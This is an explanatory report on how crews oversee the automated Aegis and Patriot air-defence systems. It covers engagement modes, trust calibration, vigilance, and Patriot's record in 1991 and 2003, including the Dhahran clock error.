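# Operator trust and human oversight in the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems

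## How Aegis and Patriot divide the work between crew and machine

Aegis and Patriot are the air-defence systems of the United States Navy and Army, respectively. Each combines radar, computers and guided missiles, and can detect an aircraft or missile, identify it and fire at it while a crew watches. Both entered service in the early 1980s and are still in use, though much rebuilt. Crews have used them to stop hostile missiles but have also shot down aircraft by mistake. An Aegis cruiser destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot batteries destroyed a British and an American jet in 2003. Judging whether crews trust these systems too much or too little requires knowing which parts of the work people still do and how many seconds they have to do them.

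### The systems and the people at the consoles

Patriot travels on trucks. The Army activated its first Patriot battalion in May 1982, according to *Patriot*, a reference page of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and 18 countries now own the system or have ordered it. It was designed for use against aircraft, but a software upgrade that the Army deployed in 1988 let it engage short-range ballistic missiles as well. PAC-3, a newer interceptor that destroys its target by flying into it, was first used in combat in 2003.

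Patriot's basic fighting unit is the battery, which has one radar, usually six to eight launchers, and a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station, from which soldiers run the rest. A battery needs about 90 soldiers, but the cabin is the only part with people inside during an air battle. According to CSIS, a tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement, a tactical control assistant gives the launch commands, and a third soldier handles communications. The U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) divides the work between the two consoles a little differently: one operator starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure that the battery does not engage friendly aircraft.

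Up to six batteries work under a battalion, which has its own cabin with similar consoles but no radar. There, a tactical director and an assistant compare the batteries' reports, settle disagreements about a track's identity and can order a battery to fire.

The U.S. Navy commissioned its first Aegis ship, the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, in 1983, and by the late 2010s had the system on 84 cruisers and destroyers. The Navy's official fact file, *AEGIS Weapon System*, describes a single automated system that handles everything from detection to kill, with a radar that can follow more than 100 targets at once. The ship also uses the same computers to fight surface vessels and submarines, so the crew has to divide its attention between air defence and other kinds of combat.

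That crew works in the combat information center, the tactical command center of most US Navy ships (Reggia and Jessee, 2020, *Building the Combat Information Center of the Future*). The captain holds the authority to fire. A tactical action officer, the senior officer on watch in the room, directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. Under them, an air warfare coordinator runs the air battle with a team of sailors who identify tracks, manage the radar, listen for electronic emissions and launch missiles. Calfee and Rowe, in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, modelled such a team in software, where its performance depends on factors including skill, experience, fatigue, weather and the number of aircraft. More people on an Aegis ship than in a Patriot cabin can therefore make an error or catch one.

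### One track, from radar to missile

The 1987 Patriot manual describes nine events in engaging a target, from searching for it to assessing whether it was destroyed. The manual leaves out classified values, and the Army has changed the software many times since, so it is a better guide to how crew and machine divide the work than to today's settings.

A Patriot battery's computer steers the radar beam across an assigned sector of sky and detects aircraft without an operator having to notice a blip. Operators can narrow the sector, but the Army advised them not to because the radar may then find a target late or miss it. Once the radar is following an aircraft steadily, the computer opens a track, its record of one detected object with position, speed and, later, identity. A digital radio link carries the track to the battalion, whose computer tries to match it with tracks from other batteries.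 If it finds a match, it sends back the identity that others have already established. A battery that has lost its link does not receive this information.

The next steps are classification (whether the object is an aircraft or a missile) and identification (whose it is). In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, outlines a decision cycle in which the machine classifies the object and people then add outside information and context.

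Crews can identify tracks by hand or automatically. In the automatic mode, software scores each track by comparing its location, speed, radio replies and any jamming with criteria that the crew entered beforehand. For example, flying in a safe-passage corridor adds points, while entering a prohibited zone subtracts them. The software labels the track an "assumed friend" or a "friend" if the score is positive enough, "hostile" if it is negative enough, and "unknown" if it falls in between. It updates the score every few seconds. Crews cannot change the value of each criterion, but they can choose among three sets of values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. The same behaviour can therefore receive a different label depending on which set the crew chooses.

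Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) is a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A valid reply in Mode 4, an encrypted military mode, overrides the score and makes the track a "true friend" at once, whether identification is manual or automatic. A missing reply is much weaker evidence, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or without the right code. Replies in Mode 3, which civil aircraft also use, carry less weight than Mode 4 replies. The U.S. Army warned in its manual that a track labelled hostile or unknown might answer correctly in Mode 3, and that an operator might then have to change the label to "friend" by hand. This is one of the few software errors described in the manual that only a person would correct.

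Once a track has an identity, a set of firing rules called the weapons control status determines whether the battery may fire on it. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), a later manual, defines three statuses. Under "weapons hold" the battery fires only in self-defence or on a formal order, under "weapons tight" only at tracks identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything not positively identified as a friend. Under the 1987 rules for automatic engagement, the computer never selects friends, selects unknowns only under weapons free, selects hostiles under weapons free or weapons tight, and selects nothing under weapons hold. A wrong identity at the previous step therefore directly affects what the system may shoot.

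The computer then works out how urgent the target is. The crew has given it a list of places to defend, ranked by importance, and for each one it computes a "time to last launch":

time to last launch = time for the target to reach the place − flight time of the defending missile

If an aircraft is 90 seconds from an airfield and a missile needs 40 seconds to get there, the crew has 50 seconds to launch. An alert appears on the console when the time left first drops below 10 seconds. The computer re-sorts the queue of eligible targets every second, but the order on the operator's screen changes only when the operator presses a switch. A blinking track number shows that the displayed order is out of date.

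Up to this point, the machine does nearly all the work in both engagement modes. The modes differ at the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator selects the target and presses the engage button. In automatic mode, a countdown runs beside each target in the queue, and the system engages the target when the countdown reaches zero. Crews can set an "operator override time" in advance, between 0 and 30 seconds, which keeps a target on the queue for at least that long before the system may fire, so any setting above zero guarantees them some time to look at it.

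Before launch, the computer confirms that nobody has changed the target's identity or put a hold on it, picks a launcher and sends one more IFF query. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the engagement, and a valid reply in Mode 1 or Mode 3 puts it on hold. If the IFF equipment is not working, which is also when the earlier identification was most likely to be wrong, the software skips the query and carries on.

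People can still intervene after that. The 1997 manual lists three override buttons for a single target. "Engage hold" blocks automatic launches against it. "Cease fire" stops further engagement but lets a missile already in the air fly on. Only "hold fire" also sends a command that destroys the missile in flight. An operator who has seconds to save a friendly aircraft must pick the right button. The crew also has blunter options. Switching off the radar destroys any missiles in flight, but the battery loses every track it holds. Putting the launchers in standby keeps them from firing even if the computer is in automatic mode.

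Public estimates of how long the whole process takes are rough. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at MIT, estimated that it takes about 20 seconds to detect the launch of a ballistic missile, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify it, and another 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, against a flight time of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile type and six to seven for another. These numbers come from open sources and are reliable only to an order of magnitude, but they give the crew's part as a minute at most. A crew can have longer to deal with a distant aircraft, because the aircraft has to come within range before a launch makes sense.

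### The modes side by side

An Aegis engagement goes through much the same stages, but the Navy sets up the automation differently. An Aegis crew programs the system with doctrine statements, which are rules entered in advance that tie a condition to an automatic response. A statement might assign a set identity to any track within a given area of sea and air, range of speeds and range of courses. The same idea appears outside Aegis in *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for combat-system manuals, which describes doctrine as something people enter by hand to select and adjust automated reactions to threats.

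*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) matches the modes of the two systems, and the table follows its pairing. For Patriot, it relies on the 1987 manual. For Aegis, it uses a 1991 Navy training manual and a naval officer's thesis, Calfee's *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (2003), so the public information about Aegis is less detailed.

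| What happens | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| People identify each track | Manual identification mode | Manual identification |
| Software identifies tracks | Automatic identification mode | Three kinds of doctrine: IFF doctrine sends queries within a chosen area, identification doctrine assigns identities, drop-track doctrine removes tracks that look false |
| The system picks out threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic mode | Auto SM doctrine (SM stands for Standard Missile) |
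| The system fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

The Aegis column shows more possible mixtures in identification, because a crew can switch on any of the three doctrines alone or all of them together. Sailors can also keep identifying tracks by hand while the system is in an automatic mode, and Kahn and colleagues report that several qualified people take part in identifying a single track. The Navy and the Army also differ in how far they want crews to rely on the automation. Drop-track doctrine removes tracks from the display, so the crew has no cue to question the removal as they could question a label on the screen.

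Neither service treats IFF as certain. The 1991 Navy manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warned sailors that the equipment might be malfunctioning and told them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short and no correct reply came, they were to assume the contact was an enemy, so the lack of a reply from an aircraft close to the ship became a reason to fire.

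Engineers have names for the two kinds of human role in the table. Hawley defines in-the-loop control as one where people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. In supervisory, or "on-the-loop", control, the system runs every part of the operation while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes when necessary. Both lie between manual control and full autonomy, where no one can intervene. Bertuccelli uses the terms management by consent, where the system acts only if a person approves, and management by exception, where it acts unless a person objects. An inattentive crew won't fire even at real threats under management by consent, but will fire at whatever the software has selected under management by exception.

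The operator's role can differ between parts of the same system. Patriot's identification mode and engagement mode are separate settings, so a crew can combine automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. The operator who presses the button is then in the loop for the shot but only supervises the identification that the shot depends on. By the time the operator has to decide, the software has labelled the track hostile and ranked it at the top of a list. The operator's consent is a real check only if the operator examines the basis for that label, and the system lets the operator fire without doing so.

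### Why Patriot has an automatic mode

Hawley regards Patriot in semi-automatic mode as a modest step up from Hawk, the missile system before it, with more help from the computer but an operator still in the loop. Automatic mode was a much larger change and did not grow out of earlier Army practice. When Hawley asked an engineer at the main contractor where its engagement logic came from, the engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard. The evidence for this origin is Hawley's memory of that conversation, though he was working on Patriot's development at the time.

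Safeguard was the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, and the United States deployed it only briefly in the 1970s. It was designed to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once people authorised it to start, the computers ran the rest. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, because there was little at that height to confuse with a warhead, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would do much less harm than a missed warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in air that friendly and civil aircraft also use, where objects are harder to tell apart. Hawley calls its engagement logic "brittle" there, meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

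Hawley also complains that automatic mode is nearly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators can influence an engagement under way. The Army's manuals list dozens of settings, but they can be read as consistent with his complaint. Most of the settings are made before an engagement: the zones, the point values, the list of defended places and the override time. Others, such as the hold and cease-fire buttons, block a result after the software has reached it. Crews can also change a track's identity in the middle of an engagement, but only if they have noticed that the identity is wrong. None of the controls lets an operator tell the system that a case is doubtful and have it reweigh the evidence accordingly.

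Hawley and the Army's manual of February 1987 differ on how crews were meant to use automatic mode. Hawley, who dates Patriot's first fielding to January 1984, recalls that the guidance then was not to use it. The manual calls automatic engagement the preferred mode because of the expected intensity of future wars. The Army may have changed its mind in between, and Hawley remembers that some in the Army had favoured automatic operation since the late 1970s. One reason to favour it was that a mass attack could bring more targets than two people at consoles could handle one by one. The argument became stronger once Patriot took on ballistic missiles, because those engagements, as Hawley accepts, are too fast and too complex for direct human control. But Patriot had one automatic mode for both mass attacks and ballistic missiles, so a crew that switched it on against missiles was relying on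 the software to tell missiles from aircraft.

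## What it means for trust to match reliability

Whether a crew should leave that judgement to the software depends on how often the software is right, but the crew can only estimate this. Its estimate can be too high or too low, and people do not always act on what they believe.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under given conditions. Trust is an operator's belief that the system will do so in the situation at hand. Reliance is how the operator acts on the output, by accepting, checking or overriding it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe a sequence in which people gather information about a system, form beliefs about it, come to trust it more or less, form an intention to rely on it or not, and then act. They call trust an attitude rather than a belief because feelings shape it as well as evidence.

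Trust alone does not determine what people do. An operator who doubts a label may still let the system fire because there is no time to check, and one who trusts the system may be too busy to switch it on. An investigator who learns that a crew accepted a wrong output therefore cannot conclude that the crew trusted it. Questionnaires about attitudes are also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others caught 18.7%.

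Calibration is the match between trust and the system's actual reliability. Operators overtrust a system when their trust exceeds what it can do, and distrust it when their trust falls short. Lee and See add the concepts of resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. When it is poor, a large drop in performance barely changes the operator's trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or mode (functional specificity) or to conditions at a particular moment (temporal specificity).

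A Patriot operator with specific trust might rely on the radar for a track's position, rely less on the software's identification of an aircraft that has not answered an IFF query, and rely even less on that identification when the link to the battalion is down. An operator with a global feeling that "Patriot works" would rely on all of these equally. That feeling could be right on average but wrong in the very cases where a person is needed. In research on trust between people, Lee and See found no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in a specific person. Asking soldiers how much they trust Patriot may therefore reveal little about how they would treat a doubtful track.

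Trust in a system can rest on its past performance, an understanding of how it works, or knowledge of what its designers built it to do. A crew that rarely sees an engagement has little past performance to go on, so the theory predicts that its trust will depend on manuals, instructors and reputation. Hearsay can strongly affect how people respond to a system. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate cancelled the effect.

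Understanding is not a complete safeguard either. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of expert railway signallers using real automation, found that how often they intervened was more closely related to their understanding of the system than to how reliable they thought it was. Signallers who understood it better were more content to leave it unmonitored. They may have been right to do so, since they could see how the system behaved in normal operation. Air-defence crews seldom get to see how their system handles engagements.

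### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished two ways that reliance on automation goes wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Automation bias, which is accepting a system's output or the absence of an alert without enough checking, is a form of misuse. In air defence, a crew misuses the system when it lets the system fire at a friendly aircraft that has been mislabelled. Ignoring a correct warning of an incoming missile is disuse.

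Misuse and disuse both happen in other industries. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, while some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate whatever they can without regard for the operators, who are left with the remaining tasks. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so neither is necessarily the operator's fault.

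For a crew that rarely sees an engagement, the prediction depends on what else the crew sees. If the system never seems to be wrong, the crew should drift towards misuse. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites experiments in which people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. If the console often raises false alerts in routine operation, the crew should drift towards disuse, because false alarms are the most common cause of disuse. The same crew could do both, dismissing alerts because they have often been false while accepting identity labels because nobody has ever contradicted them.

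*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) brought this research to the Army's air defenders. It cites a finding that the more reliable automation is, the more harm it does when it fails. But a more reliable system also fails less often, so it may still do less harm in total.

### Long watches and lost practice

In 1943 the British asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he reproduced the operators' conditions in a laboratory. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement.

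Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance in Mackworth's experiments, but urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Observers may become worse at telling signals from background, may demand stronger evidence before they report anything, or may stop paying attention for periods. A missile crew that can no longer tell right labels from wrong ones needs a clearer display or a rest. One that has become reluctant to speak up will also miss errors, but it will seldom override a correct output, and a clearer display may not change its behaviour.

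People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which observers searched rows of six disks for a slightly enlarged one. The share of rows containing a target varied from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, observers detected a smaller share of them and made fewer false reports. If the same tendency applies to a crew that almost never sees a wrong label, the crew would miss most of the wrong labels that appear.

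Participants in these experiments watched for faint or brief signals and had little else to do. A Patriot console gives an alert for an urgent target, and even a tired operator should notice it. The vigilance decrement is a better model for noticing that one label among many is wrong before any alert appears. The 30-minute figure should not be read as a limit on an actual shift.

Even an alert operator may be unable to do the job that automation leaves. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people with the rest, along with monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall. A failure is also likely to require unusual actions, so the operator who takes over needs more skill than normal work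 requires but has had less practice than a manual operator.

Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A Patriot crew with a minute to identify a missile cannot build such a picture after the alert, so it must already have been following the air battle.

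Bainbridge's most serious objection is that checking the computer is an "impossible task" for the operator. A computer can weigh more variables than a person can, and more quickly, so no one can confirm in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which results to accept.

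The argument is stronger for some parts of an engagement than for others. No operator can recompute an intercept against a ballistic missile, but an operator deciding whether a track is friendly may have information that the software lacks, such as a flight plan or a radio report. Hawley and colleagues likewise conclude that people add little where designers can fully specify the task, and more as it becomes ambiguous.

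Bainbridge's argument implies that a crew that rarely sees an engagement will be slow to recognise a wrong classification, have little basis for disputing it and fumble at the controls, for example when choosing between "cease fire" and "hold fire" with a missile already in the air. Simulator practice helps, but it cannot cover faults that nobody has foreseen. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

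### Two numbers for a crew's oversight

To test such predictions, researchers need a measure of how well people oversee a machine. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the job as signal detection, the framework that vigilance researchers use, with the system's errors as the signals. Two numbers then describe a crew:

- the catch rate, which is the share of the machine's errors that the crew catches in time
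- the wrongful-override rate, which is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the crew overrides

Neither means much alone. A crew that vetoed every engagement would catch every error and defend nothing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, makes the same point: a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. Signal detection theory combines the two numbers into one measure of how well the crew tells right from wrong:

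d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful-override rate)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A crew that catches 90% of errors and overrides 5% of correct outputs has a d′ of about 2.9. If it catches only 10% of errors and still overrides 5% of correct outputs, its d′ is about 0.4. A crew that overrides correct and incorrect outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, whatever its override rate.

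Careful operators can still have a low catch rate. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), overseers can recognise a problem only if the relevant information is available, they are able to notice it, and they interpret it correctly. When drop-track doctrine on an Aegis ship removes a track, that information is no longer available to the operators. Overseers must also have the power to change the outcome, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), so an error spotted after the missile has struck does not count as caught.

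### Why an accurate system can raise mostly false alarms

The same two kinds of error, misses and false alarms, apply to the machine, and here the rarity of real targets has a surprising effect. Suppose the system raises an alarm whenever it classifies a track as a hostile missile. Then

share of alarms that are true = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of tracks that really are missiles, h is the share of missiles that the system detects, and f is the share of other tracks that it wrongly classifies as missiles.

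The first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war provide a realistic mixture. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites Defense Science Board figures of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in that period. If each attack and each sortie counts as one track, and all the sorties are friendly, p is 9 in 41,009, or about 0.02%. With h at 99%, the system raises about nine true alarms. If f is 1 in 10,000, it also raises about four false alarms, and 68% of alarms are true. If f is 1 in 1,000, it raises about 41 false alarms, and only 18% of alarms are true.

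In that second case the system has still classified 99.9% of all tracks correctly. A crew that trusted each alarm as much as it trusted the system overall would be badly calibrated, because more than four in five alarms would point at a friendly aircraft. When the system raised no alarm, the crew could trust it almost completely, since it would miss only about one missile in a hundred. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) found the same problem in cars, where even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly be wrong if collisions are rare enough.

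Temporal specificity matters because the right level of trust can also change while the equipment stays the same. If half the tracks were missiles, as they might be in a mass attack, 99.9% of alarms would be true even with f at 1 in 1,000. Firing automatically could then be reasonable, but the same setting would be dangerous a day later in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

A crew also could not easily learn the false-alarm rate f from its own watches. Over 1,000 friendly tracks, it would have a 90% chance of seeing no false alarm if f were 1 in 10,000, and a 37% chance if f were 1 in 1,000.

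The table compares two hypothetical crews. Both review every alarm and wrongly veto 5% of the true ones, but one catches 90% of the false alarms and the other catches 10%.

| False-classification rate | Crew | Shots at missiles | Shots at friendly aircraft | Share of shots at missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | No review | 8.9 | 4.1 | 68% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Catches 90% | 8.5 | 0.4 | 95% |
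| 1 in 10,000 | Catches 10% | 8.5 | 3.7 | 70% |
| 1 in 1,000 | No review | 8.9 | 41.0 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Catches 90% | 8.5 | 4.1 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Catches 10% | 8.5 | 36.9 | 19% |

The error rates here are illustrative, and neither service has published figures to use instead. The tracks are simplified too. One attack can involve several missiles, many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, and several batteries may have tracked the same aircraft.

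The calculation still shows how much depends on the crew. A good one removes nine-tenths of the mistaken shots, while a poor one leaves the mixture almost as it was. With f at 1 in 10,000, the poor crew prevents about 0.4 shots at friendly aircraft and blocks about 0.4 shots at real missiles. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the relative harm. In general, review helps only if

catch rate × false alarms × harm of a mistaken shot > wrongful-override rate × true alarms × harm of a missile let through

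As the machine improves, only the left side shrinks. If the two harms were equal, even the crew that catches 90% would do more harm than good once f fell below about 1 in 83,000. A crew should therefore override a mediocre classifier often but a nearly perfect one very rarely.

### When crew and machine rely on the same data

The table assumes that the crew can tell false alarms from true ones, which requires evidence that the machine did not use or did not weigh properly. If a friendly aircraft's transponder is broken and the crew can see only a console showing no reply and a "hostile" label, false alarms look just like true ones. A crew that vetoes 5% of alarms will then veto 5% of each kind. With f at 1 in 10,000, that leaves 8.5 shots at missiles and 3.9 at friendly aircraft. The share of shots aimed at missiles is 68%, the same as with no review, but the crew has blocked some necessary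 shots.

Something close to this can happen in the field. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was still waiting for its communications equipment. Brookings cites the British finding that the crew therefore lacked the widest possible picture of the airspace.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements raises accuracy. In air defence, an air controller's voice report or a visual check from another aircraft could provide an independent judgement. A second screen may not, because Patriot cabins share track identities, and two cabins can show the same wrong identity because one received it from the other. The larger team on an Aegis ship can also make a shared mistake if everyone takes a label from the same display.

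## How reliable the systems have been, and what crews could know of it

A crew with only its console to go on will judge the label on a track by what it knows of the system's past performance. That performance has three parts, which can vary separately. Interceptor success is whether a missile destroys its target once launched. Correct identification is whether the software gives a track the right type and allegiance. Uptime is the share of time the equipment is running. A battery could run for weeks and hit everything it fired at, but still be firing at the wrong aircraft. Most of the public argument has been about interceptors, although a crew's judgement can add most to identification.

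### The shrinking success rate of 1991

Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War, and about 80 came down in or near the two countries. Patriot batteries fired at about 44 of them, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), written by members of a panel that the American Physical Society had appointed to examine the dispute over Patriot's results.

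On 15 February 1991, during the Gulf War, President Bush told workers at the Raytheon plant that made Patriot missiles that the system had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, a Christian Science Monitor article published 19 months later, opens with his claim. By then the Army was claiming far fewer successes, as the table shows. The table's figures come from Sullivan and colleagues, the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, and Hildreth's (1992) study for Congress, *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*.

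| Date | What the Army claimed |
|---|---|
| March 1991 | 96% success |
| May 1991 | 69% success |
| December 1991 | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | 59% success overall; 52% of warheads destroyed, 25% with high confidence |

The overall figure for April 1992 is higher than the warhead figure because the Army also counted it as a success when a Patriot pushed a Scud off course and the Scud did no significant damage in the defended area.

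The evidence behind these numbers was poor. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the two main sources for an assessment that put success at about 70%. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had filled in from telephone calls. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The other counted a warhead as destroyed in the air by Patriot unless someone had found damage on the ground, though some units had not looked. It relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached the impact sites days or weeks after the impacts, often after people had filled in the craters.

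The Army then redid its analysis, and GAO reviewed the cases in which the Army was most confident. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, for about 9% of engagements. For another 16% the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The 9% is only the share that the Army could prove, though it is often read as Patriot's success rate. GAO concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to say how well Patriot did.

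In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, Lewis and Postol (1993) analysed television footage of 33 attempts to hit 18 Scuds and found no clear case of a destroyed warhead. A news camera takes 30 frames a second, and a Scud at interception height moves about 70 metres between frames. A Patriot has to explode within roughly 10 metres of a Scud to be effective, so the footage cannot confirm a hit. It can show a large miss, because the fireball stays almost still and serves as a fixed point. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only when the gap between the fireball and the Scud was at least about three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. In one attempt over Riyadh, the gap was nine times that distance, or about 630 metres if the Patriot exploded close to the Scud's path.

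GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) rejected this kind of video evidence. The experts GAO consulted objected that the frame rate was too low, that a single camera cannot measure depth and that broadcasters might have spliced the tapes. GAO did no technical review of its own. Sullivan and colleagues did, and found the objections "largely wanting". Their reasoning is more convincing, because a low frame rate can make a close call uncertain but cannot make a hit look like a miss of several hundred metres. But the footage covers only part of the war, and the panel did not produce its own success rate.

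The best argument on the Army's side was the lack of devastation. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, told the House committee that more than 30 Scuds had fallen in each of the inhabited areas, where exploding warheads would have left unmistakable ruins. But the committee found that some Scuds that Patriot had not engaged also broke up and landed as duds or burned only partly, so the lack of an explosion is weak evidence that Patriot prevented one. Israeli officers, who had done their own study during the war, credited Patriot with destroying one warhead and perhaps partly damaging two more.

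Crews had their own reason to believe the high figures. The Patriot interceptors used in 1991 exploded near their targets and sprayed them with fragments. The operator's panel showed a "fusing symbol" when an interceptor's signal cut off at the expected moment. According to the Patriot office's chief engineer, the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance, with little or no chance of destroying the warhead, and the system would still record a kill. On Patriot's first day of operation in Israel, batteries reported hits on missiles that then exploded on the ground.

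The House committee also found that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots fired in the war, or about 71 missiles, went after debris or false targets. Better interceptors would not have fixed this, because the failure was in classification. The modified Scuds broke up as they fell, and the system had trouble telling the warhead from the pieces around it. The crew could see the same symbol whether a Patriot exploded next to a warhead or an empty fuel tank.

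### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot battery responsible for that area, never fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

To follow a Scud, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection to predict where it will be next. It then processes only the radar returns from the range gate, a small region around that point. If it finds an object in the gate, it confirms the object as a Scud.

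The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. For the prediction, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, using registers that held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost a sliver of time on every tick. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times:

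clock error = 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s

shift of the range gate = 0.34 s × about 2,000 m/s ≈ 690 m

The error grew in step with the running time, as GAO's calculations show:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot loses a Scud when the range gate, the area its radar searches for the target, has shifted by half or more. This happens after about 20 hours of continuous running. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times as far as it takes to lose a Scud. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock to zero and taken 60 to 90 seconds.

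The Army had known of the drift since 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the gate after eight hours. Officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they did not use the data to work out when a battery would stop tracking Scuds. On 21 February they sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that a correction was on its way. The message gave no number of hours, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

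Alpha Battery's crew should have trusted the system less with each hour since its last restart, even though it was doing very well by the measure of uptime. Given a figure of 20 hours, they would have known how much less. Without one, they had to guess whether four days counted as "very long". The software had discarded the radar returns that would have revealed the Scud, so the console was unlikely to help and showed no wrong label to question.

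Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders were the best means of finding such a fault, but American commanders declined to attach them for fear of shutting the system down. Israeli commanders did attach recorders to some of their batteries and passed the data to the Army. Operators in an ordinary cabin could print engagement data only by pressing a button during the engagement, and they seldom did.

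### What "two of eleven" counts

Sources often give Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq as two friendly aircraft shot down in 11 engagements, or 18%. Hawley describes the 11 differently in two accounts. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts all engagements by American batteries: nine successful shots at ballistic missiles and the shootdowns of a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. His 2017 account refers to two out of 11 "ballistic missile engagements".

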